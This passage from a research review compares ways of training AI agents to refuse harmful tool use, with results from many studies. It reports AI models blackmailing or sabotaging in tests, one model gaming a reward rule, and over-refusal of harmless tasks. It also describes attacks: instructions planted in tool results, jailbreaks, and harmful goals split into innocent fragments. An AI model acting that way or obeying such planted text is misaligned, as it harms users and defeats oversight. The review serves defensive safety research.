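Xie and colleagues compared models trained on ToolSafety with models trained on ToolAlign, an older and smaller dataset. They used 55 harmful requests and 55 cases in which a tool returned something harmful after a benign request, all from an earlier benchmark called ToolSword.

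To test refusals when harm appears at later steps, they recorded their Llama model, fine-tuned without safety data, carrying out AgentHarm tasks. They then inserted harmful text from the chat dataset BeaverTails into one of the later tool results. Each tested model received this edited record and wrote only the final response. The table shows how often the models refused, by where the harmful text appeared.

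| Model and safety data | In the request | In a single tool result | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToolAlign | 82% | 33% | 16% | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToolSafety | 95% | 93% | 71% | 72% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolAlign | 98% | 56% | 34% | 26% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolSafety | 100% | 82% | 99% | 94% | 93% | 100% |

ToolAlign taught both models to refuse harmful requests, but they refused at most half of the cases in which harm appeared at step 2 or later. Across all the later steps, Llama refused 14% and Qwen 36% with ToolAlign, compared with 77% and 97% with ToolSafety. Copies trained without safety data refused about 75% of harmful requests but less than 2% of harmful tool results, whether they came early or late.

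The fall in refusals seems to come more from moving the harm into a tool result than from moving it to a later step, although Xie and colleagues present it as a weakness in multi-step tasks. With ToolAlign, moving the harm from the request to a single tool result lowered refusal by 49 points for Llama and 42 for Qwen. Moving it to a later step lowered refusal by about 20 more points for each model. This split is rough because the tests used different tasks and harmful texts. Refusal also didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer, and all four models refused at least slightly more often at step 5 than at step 2.

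Prefilling makes the comparison fair by giving every model the same tool results. But it also gives ToolSafety an advantage, since its multi-step examples have the same layout: two to five steps, harm in the last result, then a refusal. The inserted text came from a chat dataset and did not necessarily suit the tool that returned it, a fault Xie and colleagues criticised in ToolAlign. Because the models didn't choose their own tool calls, the test can't detect harmful actions an agent takes before its final response.

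In a similar test, tool results contained planted instructions, such as an order to transfer money or post a message. Without safety data, each model refused 0.6% of these attacks. With ToolAlign, Llama refused 10.5% and Qwen 26.2%, and with ToolSafety they refused 76.7% and 94.2%. Prompt injections make up only about 2% of ToolSafety's examples before the multi-step extension, so much of this ability probably came from its other examples of harmful tool results. These scores count only refusals, so they don't show whether the office assistant would still summarise the supplier's quote after noticing the planted instruction.

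### New tools

Xie and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorised responses for particular tools by comparing ToolSafety's tools with the 75 in AgentHarm. No names matched. They then used embeddings of the tool descriptions to find the five training tools most similar to each AgentHarm tool, and read the descriptions. Most AgentHarm tools had a close counterpart in the training data, but about ten did not, including one for transferring money.

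They conclude that safety carries over to unseen tools. But they give no separate refusal rate for tasks that use those ten tools, and the average over all of AgentHarm could hide poor results on those tasks. The comparison supports the narrower claim that the refusals don't depend on the tools' exact names.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. In one attack, the user asks for two small functions that each return a fragment of a delete command, then asks the agent to join the fragments and run the result. Dai and colleagues held out whole families of tools, training their defence on 55 tasks with file-system tools and testing it on 295 tasks in eight other environments, including databases, a terminal and shopping sites. They also tested it on AgentDojo, in which the attacks are planted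 instructions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Unseen tools, before → after | AgentDojo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% |

The defence carried over almost completely to unseen tools and caused no unnecessary refusals in 30 benign tasks from three of the new environments. It carried over much less well to a new kind of attack. On AgentDojo, attack success fell by only about a third for Qwen and Ministral, and hardly at all for Gemma.

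Dai and colleagues froze the model's weights instead of fine-tuning it on a data mixture. They trained an add-on that reads the conversation so far and gives the model eight extra vectors before each action. Their results show that an agent can learn to stop harmful tasks with one family of tools and do the same with others, but ordinary fine-tuning might not achieve this.

The source of the example responses also affected how well the behaviour carried over. When the add-on for Qwen3.5-9B learned from that model's own safe responses, the agent stopped safely in 94% of the situations used in training and 95% of those from held-out tasks. With responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 84% and 67%, and with responses from Kimi-K2.5, they were 66% and 56%. This gives agent developers another reason to consider training a model on its own responses, which also reduced over-refusal in chat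 models.

*ToolHazard* (2026) reports similar transfer for indirect harm. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in simulated environments with planted attacks, then tested them in different environments with very different tools. The models became safer and better at benign tasks in the new environments and on AgentDojo, and they resisted attack strategies absent from training. The training combined examples of ordinary work with a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, so an agent that did nothing received no reward. We therefore can't infer from this result what a fixed set of refusals would have achieved.

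### New categories of harm

ToolSafety and AgentHarm categorise harm differently, but their categories overlap heavily. Before the multi-step extension, ToolSafety had 701 examples about terrorism and organised crime and 156 about copyright, and AgentHarm tests both categories. AgentAlign's eight categories include cybercrime and online fraud, which are also in AgentHarm. The high refusal rates on AgentHarm therefore show that models can refuse new requests in familiar categories, but not how they would respond to kinds of harm missing from their safety data.

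ToolSafety's direct examples are spread unevenly across categories of harm, with 876 about violence and 81 about misinformation. If refusal depends on practice with each category, models trained on ToolSafety should refuse a smaller share of harmful tasks in the rare categories. Xie and colleagues report only overall results for AgentHarm, but breaking these down by category would provide some evidence without further training.

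A proper experiment would remove a whole category of harm from the safety data. With AgentAlign, this would mean training eight models, each without the refusals from one category, and testing each on its omitted category. All eight would need the same number of refusals, so that the missing category was the only difference. The developer would also have to remove closely related requests from the other categories. Identity theft, for example, can count as either a privacy violation or fraud, so the training data for a model without the privacy category might still contain many similar requests under fraud.

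The test set would have to be larger than AgentHarm. The version used here averages only 16 harmful tasks per category, so a single task would change a category's result by about 6 points.

A similar experiment could hold out the refusals for one family of tools, for example by removing every refusal that involves a payment tool but keeping the ordinary payment tasks. This would match the common situation in which a developer adds a tool to an existing agent and has many examples of its normal use but no refusals. It would also be a harder test than removing payment tools altogether, because every payment request in the training data would lead to action.

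The closest result for subjects left out of training comes from a 2026 OpenAI study of good behaviour in general. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. These models did better than models given the same amount of computation on more than 80% of over 50 outside benchmarks. Training on health situations alone also improved behaviour in other fields. This makes transfer between categories of harm plausible for agents, but these models learned from rewards for broad traits, whereas a typical refusal dataset only shows which requests to decline.

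### Languages, repeated attempts and jailbreaks

ToolSafety is entirely in English. Xie and colleagues tested their trained Llama model on AgentHarm in four other languages and, separately, in English with a jailbreak prompt.

| Test | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.1% | 5.1% |
| Chinese | 72.2% | 7.6% |
| French | 71.6% | 9.4% |
| German | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Spanish | 68.2% | 9.4% |
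| English, with a jailbreak | 65.9% | 15.0% |

The refusal rate fell by 4 to 8 points in the other languages. The largest fall was in Spanish, at 14 of 176 tasks. The rise in harm scores is harder to interpret, because the same model's English harm score ranged from 7.3% to 9.1% when Xie and colleagues changed the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Its English refusal rate stayed between about 75% and 78% under those settings, so the fall in refusals is more convincing. All four languages are widely used, and refusals may carry over less well to languages with little text in a model's original training data.

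A user can also repeat a request until the agent complies. When Xie and colleagues ran each harmful task 16 times and counted it as refused only if every response was safe, the refusal rate fell from 76.1% to 67.6% and the harm score rose from 7.8% to 10.1%. If the model refused a task once, it usually refused it every time.

The jailbreak raised Llama's harm score from 5.07% to 15.00%. The safety data still gave substantial protection, since the copy trained without it had a harm score of 39.7% under the same attack and refused only 4.5% of the tasks. The attack failed against Qwen2.5-7B trained on ToolSafety, whose refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.9% to 89.2%, while its harm score fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Both models faced one fixed attack on AgentHarm, whereas a determined attacker would try several and adapt them to the agent's responses.

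### From explicit misuse to subtler harm

Sun, Liu and Weng showed more clearly how the benefit shrinks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, then tested the model's safety on AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench and their own benchmark, Safety Over Depth for Agents (SODA).

SODA has 16 simulated environments, including a bank account, an email system, a hospital's records and a smart home. Each environment has five scenarios, and each scenario has five directly harmful requests, for 400 requests in all. One user asks the agent to cancel the health benefits of an employee who complained of discrimination, and another asks it to delete emails that investigators might need.

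The benchmark also varies how many ordinary tasks the agent completes before the harmful request, from 0 to 20. These tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email, use the same tools. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges whether the agent took, or meant to take, a harmful action. Sun and colleagues adapted the other two benchmarks in the same way. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent behaved safely.

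| Test | Model | No earlier tasks | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Original | 60.8% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| AgentHarm | Trained on AgentAlign | 100.0% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| SODA | Original | 44.1% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| SODA | Trained on AgentAlign | 91.4% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Original | 49.1% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
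| Agent-SafetyBench | Trained on AgentAlign | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

With no earlier tasks, training eliminated all the unsafe behaviour on AgentHarm and about 85% of it on SODA, but only 30% on Agent-SafetyBench. The trained model also lost much of its skill at calling tools, so some of its apparent safety could have come from incompetence. This matters less on AgentHarm and SODA, where the judge also counted harmful intentions as unsafe.

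SODA's environments are new to the trained model, but many of their tools resemble AgentAlign's tools for email, files and web search. Sun and colleagues report only a single average for all 16 environments. Separate results would need no new experiments and would show whether the model was as safe with hospital records or a smart home as it was with email.

More importantly, many of Agent-SafetyBench's cases test for carelessness rather than malice, and AgentAlign was not designed to teach an agent when to stop and check. Even so, the 64.5% score is higher than that of any of the 16 agents tested in the original Agent-SafetyBench paper.

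Sun and colleagues note that Agent-SafetyBench's judge is stricter than theirs, which could explain part of the smaller gain. The stricter judge probably doesn't explain all of it, because the original model scored slightly higher on Agent-SafetyBench than on SODA.

#### Longer sessions

The original model became safer as it completed more ordinary tasks, with its SODA score rising from 44.1% to 72.5%. All seven models in the main experiment improved in this way, by 9 to 52 points. Most of the effect seems to come from the ordinary requests, because every model still became safer when Sun and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the agent's replies with random text. They suggest that a history of ordinary tasks brings out a more cautious "agent persona", but they did not test this directly.

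By contrast, the trained model's score on SODA fell from 91.4% to 82.4% after five tasks, then partly recovered to 86.2% after 20. This may be because each AgentAlign conversation contains a single request, so the model learned to refuse harmful requests at the start of a conversation and never saw one follow completed tasks. A developer could test this by placing ordinary tasks before some of the refusals in the training data.

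Together, these two trends mean that the safety data helps much less when the harmful request comes later in a session. The trained model's advantage shrinks from 47 points at the start to 14 after 20 tasks on SODA, from 39 to 17 on AgentHarm, and from 15 to 5 on Agent-SafetyBench. Most safety benchmarks put the harmful request first, where the original model does worst, so their results probably overstate how much safety data helps an agent that works through many tasks in one session.

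### Why the gains shrink

Explicit misuse is easy for a model to recognise. Each of AgentAlign's refusals follows a request that a language model wrote to serve a harmful purpose, so the model in training can lower its loss by learning to detect such purposes, without learning to predict what a tool call will do. Detecting a harmful purpose is enough to reject the fake security notice, but the model would have to predict a clean-up command's effects to notice that it would delete a colleague's files.

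*AgentBoundary* (2026) provides evidence that this weakness is common. Its benchmark uses 2,787 families of matched tasks to measure how well agents complete authorised work and how well they block harm. No system tested both did well consistently at authorised work and reliably blocked covert harm. The paper concludes that agents must reason about the effects of their actions, not just how a request appears.

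Putting example refusals in the conversation instead of fine-tuning also works best when the test resembles the examples. Sun and colleagues put up to 20 harmful requests and short refusals into the conversation before testing seven models. On SODA, which closely resembled these examples, the models behaved safely in 90% to 99% of cases. On AgentHarm, five of the models became safer, but the share of cases handled safely fell from 74% to 64% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 63% to 22% for Qwen3-30B.

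*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* proposes a more fundamental explanation, which is that a task has a more complex relationship to a safe way of doing it than to just any way of doing it. For example, an office assistant can use the same steps to send almost any file to Priya. To do so safely, it has to consider what the file contains, whether Priya should see it and whether the user has the right to share it. The answers change from file to file, so examples with some files may teach the agent little about others.

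The paper supports this argument with mathematical analysis and two experiments, one with a simulated quadcopter and one with a language-model agent that uses customer-management software. In both experiments, a model learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks. If the argument is right, more examples of the same few tasks would do little to make an agent safer on other tasks. The argument applies more clearly to safe completions than to refusals, because a refusal can be much the same whatever the task. But an agent still has to recognise when to refuse, which can be just as hard.

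### Teaching reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* compares training on cases similar to the test with training on the reasons for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, each giving the agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the agent did not take the unethical option.

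In another version of the data, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses contained more discussion of the agent's values, although the agent behaved well in both versions. Their chat dataset of ethical advice was much less like the test. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in the three test scenarios.

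| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions and reasons | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Adding reasons helped much more than showing good actions alone. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset, so differences in the amount of data don't explain this. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, though it had only about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

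Both approaches scored 1% on the original test, but they differed in a separate automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. A developer who relied on the original test would have missed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can therefore make a problem harder to detect without solving much of it.

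Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in released models. Developers trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues also report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the audit shows why such a score can't establish that a model is safe in other situations.

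Even a small change to the situation can affect how often a model misbehaves. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that some of the safety training was tied to the Claude character, and that in other roles the model drew on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction.

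To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail, but training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories may help because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter.

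Related experiments by Anthropic suggest that such documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. Researchers trained models on documents that explained different values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. The models then expressed different views about art, transport and politics, each in line with the values in its documents. In a more realistic test, models first trained on such documents behaved better in complex agent tasks after further training on simple one-turn conversations.

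Agent developers might get similar benefits by adding reasons to their refusal and safe-completion trajectories. If the office assistant learns that the fake security notice is wrong because it tricks people into giving away passwords, it may be more likely to reject a fake login page or a phone script with the same purpose. Kutasov and colleagues' results don't establish this, because their tests did not measure refusal of harmful requests. Their Claude models are also far more capable than the models in the ToolSafety and AgentAlign experiments. A smaller model might learn to repeat the reasons without being able to apply them to a new case.

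## When should safety data enter training, and does its effect last?

Developers can add safety data during supervised fine-tuning, in a separate stage afterward, or during later reinforcement learning. One agent that learned from safety trajectories during supervised fine-tuning kept nearly all of the benefit through a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. That result doesn't show that the benefit would survive a long round. No study described here trains the same agent on the same safety data at different stages.

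### Before, during or after task training

Most of the agents discussed so far, including those trained on AgentAlign and ToolSafety, learned ordinary tasks and safety in the same round of SFT. This is simple, and the ordinary tasks help limit over-refusal.

Putting safety training first is riskier than putting it last, because later training on completed tasks can weaken refusal, as Hahm and colleagues found. A final safety stage avoids this problem, at least until someone fine-tunes the model again, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. It may also need little data, since training on a single refusal restored most of the lost safety in some chat models. But a final stage of only refusals could make an agent overcautious.

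Many developers now follow SFT with reinforcement learning, often using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task *G* times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*. Training then makes the choices in that attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the office assistant tries eight times to send the meeting minutes and succeeds six times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives each success an advantage of 0.25 and each failure an advantage of −0.75. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Refusing to send the minutes counts as a failure, so training on ordinary tasks can make an agent refuse less, and it can earn a reward for stopping only on harmful or hazardous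 tasks.

### SCOPE after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks

*Beyond Task Completion* tests whether safety learned in SFT survives this pressure. Kang and colleagues took the agent they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, safe completions and refusals, and trained it further on 961 new ordinary tasks. Each update used eight attempts at each of four tasks. The reward depended only on the finished work, and none of the tasks called for a refusal.

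Success on OSWorld rose from 49.72% to 54.17%, a gain of 16 tasks out of 361. Attack avoidance on OS-BLIND fell from 66.30% to 64.30%, a loss of 6 tasks out of 300. Since the original model avoided only 5% of attacks, the agent kept about 97% of the improvement in attack avoidance it had gained from SFT.

This is encouraging, but the training was short. One pass through the 961 tasks takes about 240 updates and 7,700 attempts, while developers of large models now run many millions of attempts. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also one-fifteenth of the rate in SFT. Kang and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the current training horizon", and a slow decline could become serious over a run hundreds of times longer.

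The result also comes from one run. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B six times with identical settings, the share of harmful tasks refused ranged from 75% to 94%. A 2-point change in a single run could therefore be chance, and another run could produce a larger fall.

The OS-BLIND score also cannot show whether the agent refused less often but handled more hazards correctly. A better test would continue training for thousands of updates, count refusals, safe completions and accidental failures separately throughout, and repeat the run with a small share of safety tasks in the mixture.

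### Why reinforcement learning can leave refusals alone

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, helps to explain why SCOPE's agent could have kept its refusals. Reflection wanted to predict which of a model's habits would grow or shrink during reinforcement learning. If a habit appears in a fraction *π* of attempts, its log-odds *L* = log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) change at roughly this rate:

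$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here *κη* is a constant for the training recipe, and *g* is how much better attempts with the habit score than attempts without it, in standard deviations. A habit grows if *g* is positive, shrinks if it is negative and barely changes if it is near zero. Reflection measured *π* and *g* before training and used the formula to predict whether specific misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. A related formula predicted gains in reward across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

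Refusing an ordinary task gets no reward, so *g* is negative for refusals in SCOPE's second stage. But how fast the log-odds of refusing change also depends on the refusal rate, *π*. At a refusal rate of 50%, *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.25, and at 1% it is about 0.01, so the log-odds change 25 times more slowly. This is because an agent that almost never refuses ordinary tasks produces few refusals for training to discourage. SFT on completed tasks, by contrast, raises the probability of acting in every example, even when the model was already going to act.

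Reflection did not apply the formula to SCOPE. The formula covers only the tasks in training, so if an agent becomes less likely to stop on ordinary tasks, it can't predict how much less likely the agent will be to stop on harmful ones. The risk is probably greatest when the ordinary tasks contain login pages, pop-ups or security warnings, since an agent that wrongly stops at these would learn to carry on.

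### A separate safety teacher for Beam

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding and agent tasks. Reflection kept its safety data out of the main round of agent training. It trained two copies of the same model, an "agentic teacher" and an "alignment teacher", and then combined them by distillation, in which a student model learns to match the teachers' predictions on responses the student writes.

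Each teacher went through SFT and then reinforcement learning. Safety examples made up 1.62% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples but only 0.18% of the tokens. Reflection created them by having a model read its safety policy and write several responses with reasoning. A judge removed responses that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones, and a second model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The training examples did not include the policy, so the alignment teacher had to learn to reason without it. After each round, Reflection looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the data.

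In the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Most were single-turn requests, but some involved tools and covered planted instructions and dangerous tool calls. The judge passed a response if the model answered a harmless request, or if it met a harmful one by refusing or steering toward something safe. For the tool tasks, the judge also received the unsafe action to look for. Reflection left out tasks that the model already handled reliably after SFT, since these would teach it little.

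The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the change at each later stage on Reflection's own chat test:

| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |

These are relative changes. If each figure compares a stage with the one before it, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. Distillation thus removed more than half of the safety gain from reinforcement learning, along with most of the over-refusal. Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model. The imbalance between harmful and harmless tasks may have contributed to over-refusal, because a model that refused every safety task would pass five out of six.

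Reflection also compared alignment teachers of two sizes, using the same data and recipe. Going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by a relative 48.7%. The pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, so the larger teacher was slightly less safe. Over-refusal in small agents may therefore overstate the problem for large ones. But this comparison used an early version of the chat test, so it doesn't show how size affects refusals of harmful tool calls.

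### K2-Horizon's weakness with tools

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest model, the developers trained separate experts with reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with SFT. The experts covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. None focused on safety, although the supervised data may have included safety examples.

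The developers tested the finished model on 311 agent tasks with the same tools and software as three other models:

| Measure | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests refused | 58.2% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Direct harmful requests without usable harmful help | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Planted instructions without usable harmful help | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
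| Benign tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon refused none of the benign tasks, but its safety depended heavily on the form of the request. In chat, it scored 97.6% on refusing harmful content. As an agent, it refused 84.3% of direct requests for general malicious tasks, 30.0% of malicious tasks involving files and 23.1% of those involving harmful code. GLM-5.2 refused 85.0% of the file tasks, so a model can learn to refuse them, but all four models did poorly on the code tasks. The developers conclude that refusal training for chat carries over only partly to tool use.

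The largest model was no safer than the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller model gave no usable harmful help on 59.1% of all malicious tasks, compared with 58.3% for the largest. Its completion rate on benign tasks was also 19 percentage points lower, so weaker skill may account for some of its safety. *K2-Horizon* attributes the agents' weak safety to the training recipe rather than to size. Without a version trained on a different safety mixture, we can't tell which part of the recipe is responsible.

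### Rewards for acting, refusing or asking

An agent that learns from its own attempts needs a reward that distinguishes good caution from bad. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, by Zeyang Sha and colleagues, sets this reward with simple rules. The agent practises with simulated tools and can ask the user for confirmation, which the simulation gives or refuses at random.

| Situation | What earns the reward |
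|---|---|
| Benign request | A well-formed tool call, without asking for confirmation |
| Malicious request | A refusal and no tool call |
| Benign request for a risky action | Asking first, then doing as the user answers |
| Malicious tool result | Alerting the user, then doing as the user answers |

Simple reward rules can miss unsafe behavior and penalize safe behavior. Sha and colleagues' reward for malicious requests at first checked only for the marker that opens a tool call, and the model learned to attempt calls without it. They then added a classifier to check that the agent had refused. The rule for malicious requests would also penalize an agent that refuses partway through a task. In the office example with draft.txt, the agent would lose the whole reward for making the harmless call that opens the file.

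Agarwal and colleagues have a language model compare attempts at the same task instead of applying fixed rules. Four attempts make six pairs, and an attempt scores 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. These scores can rank four attempts even when all are acceptable. A judge that labeled each one "appropriate" would give them equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them.

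The effect depended on the starting model. Training made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful tasks, but it made Phi-4 less cautious. Phi-4's refusals fell from 43% to 19% on AgentHarm's benign tasks and from 94% to 88% on harmful ones, and attacks through planted instructions succeeded more often. Agarwal and colleagues compared each open-weight model with the same model before this training, so their main results can't show whether reinforcement learning works better than SFT.

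### RUBAS: a checklist for each task

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, did make that comparison. They had GPT-5.1 write 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign) and a checklist for each. The checklists cover the choice of tools, the inputs to the tools, the safety of the final response and helpfulness. Programs check every item except refusals, which a language model judges. If *p* is the weighted share of items met in one area and *w* is the weight of that area, the reward is

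$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the office assistant ignores the planted instruction in the supplier's quote and emails the summary to Priya, but doesn't warn the user. It might score 1 in three areas by meeting every item, and 0 for the final response by meeting only half. With equal weights, its reward would be (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which is below the full reward of 1 but much higher than the reward for leaking the folder. Loye and colleagues also subtract 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning before the final response, and give unfinished attempts −0.5.

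For the supervised baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated trajectories and a safety classifier filtered them. Another baseline used reinforcement learning with rules adapted from Sha and colleagues. Risk in the table is averaged over four agent-safety tests, including AgentHarm, and lower is safer.

| Model | Measure | Original | SFT | Simple rules | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Risk | 52.7% | 39.1% | 24.2% | 15.9% |
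| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 83.7% | 57.6% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Risk | 54.8% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | BFCL | 85.3% | 57.0% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Risk | 37.1% | 36.8% | – | 28.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | BFCL | 68.4% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

RUBAS made all three models safer than SFT did and harmed tool use less. Simple rules achieved most of that improvement on the two Qwen models, so reinforcement learning itself seems to matter more than the detailed checklist. The checklist mattered more for GLM-4.7-Flash, which stopped making usable tool calls when trained with simple rules.

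SFT taught Qwen3-8B to avoid explicit misuse, lowering its AgentHarm harm score from 52.9% to 8.1%. But on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 21.9%. It also rose in the other two models, reaching 36.0% in GLM-4.7-Flash. Loye and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches superficial signs of safety that don't carry over to unfamiliar threats.

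The baseline may also have been weak because the Qwen models were trained to imitate Gemini. They lost 26 to 28 points on BFCL afterward, which fits the earlier evidence that a capable agent can get worse when it copies another model's way of using tools. The BFCL score here covers only the benchmark's live and non-live sections, so it doesn't show how any of these methods affects long tasks with several user requests.

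### FATE: learning from repaired failures

The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is much smaller in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026). In its method, FATE, an agent repairs its own mistakes. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks identify the failures. For each failure, the same model reads the task, its failed attempt and the check results, then writes eight possible repairs.

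In one example, the user wants a flight's arrival time added to a travel note. The email with the time also contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. In the chosen repair, the agent copies only the arrival time into the note and sends nothing. FATE thus turns an unsafe attempt into a safe-completion trajectory.

Many repairs are still unsafe or refuse too much, so FATE runs them from the same starting point and scores them on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal and valid tool use. It discards any that fall below a minimum on the last three. It then discards any repair that another one beats on at least one score and at least matches on the rest. The model trains on the best of those left, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and FATE repeats the process with the updated model's failures.

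Yin and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen3-8B, using AgentDojo and AgentHarm tasks held out from training. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Attacks succeeded (AgentDojo) | Tasks completed under attack (AgentDojo) | Harmful requests carried out (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| SFT on the failed attempts | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| SFT on unfiltered repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
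| SFT on filtered repairs | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| SFT, then a reward for safety only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

SFT on filtered repairs achieved about 90% of the reduction in successful attacks and harmful compliance. Reinforcement learning improved each measure by another 3 to 5 points, but when the reward covered only safety, the agent completed fewer tasks than after SFT alone. With the full method, more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

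The tests may help explain why SFT did so much better here than in RUBAS. Yin and colleagues trained on some tasks from two benchmarks and tested on other tasks from the same two, while in RUBAS, successful injections increased on a separate benchmark. SFT may be enough for familiar kinds of task, and reinforcement learning may be more useful for unfamiliar ones.

The quality of the examples is another possible reason. FATE kept only repairs that preserved the user's legitimate task. It also used LoRA, whereas RUBAS updated the whole model. The source of the examples probably explains less, because repairs from a stronger model worked nearly as well as the agent's own. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own attempts that scored highest on the RUBAS checklists would give a fairer supervised baseline and show how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement learning.
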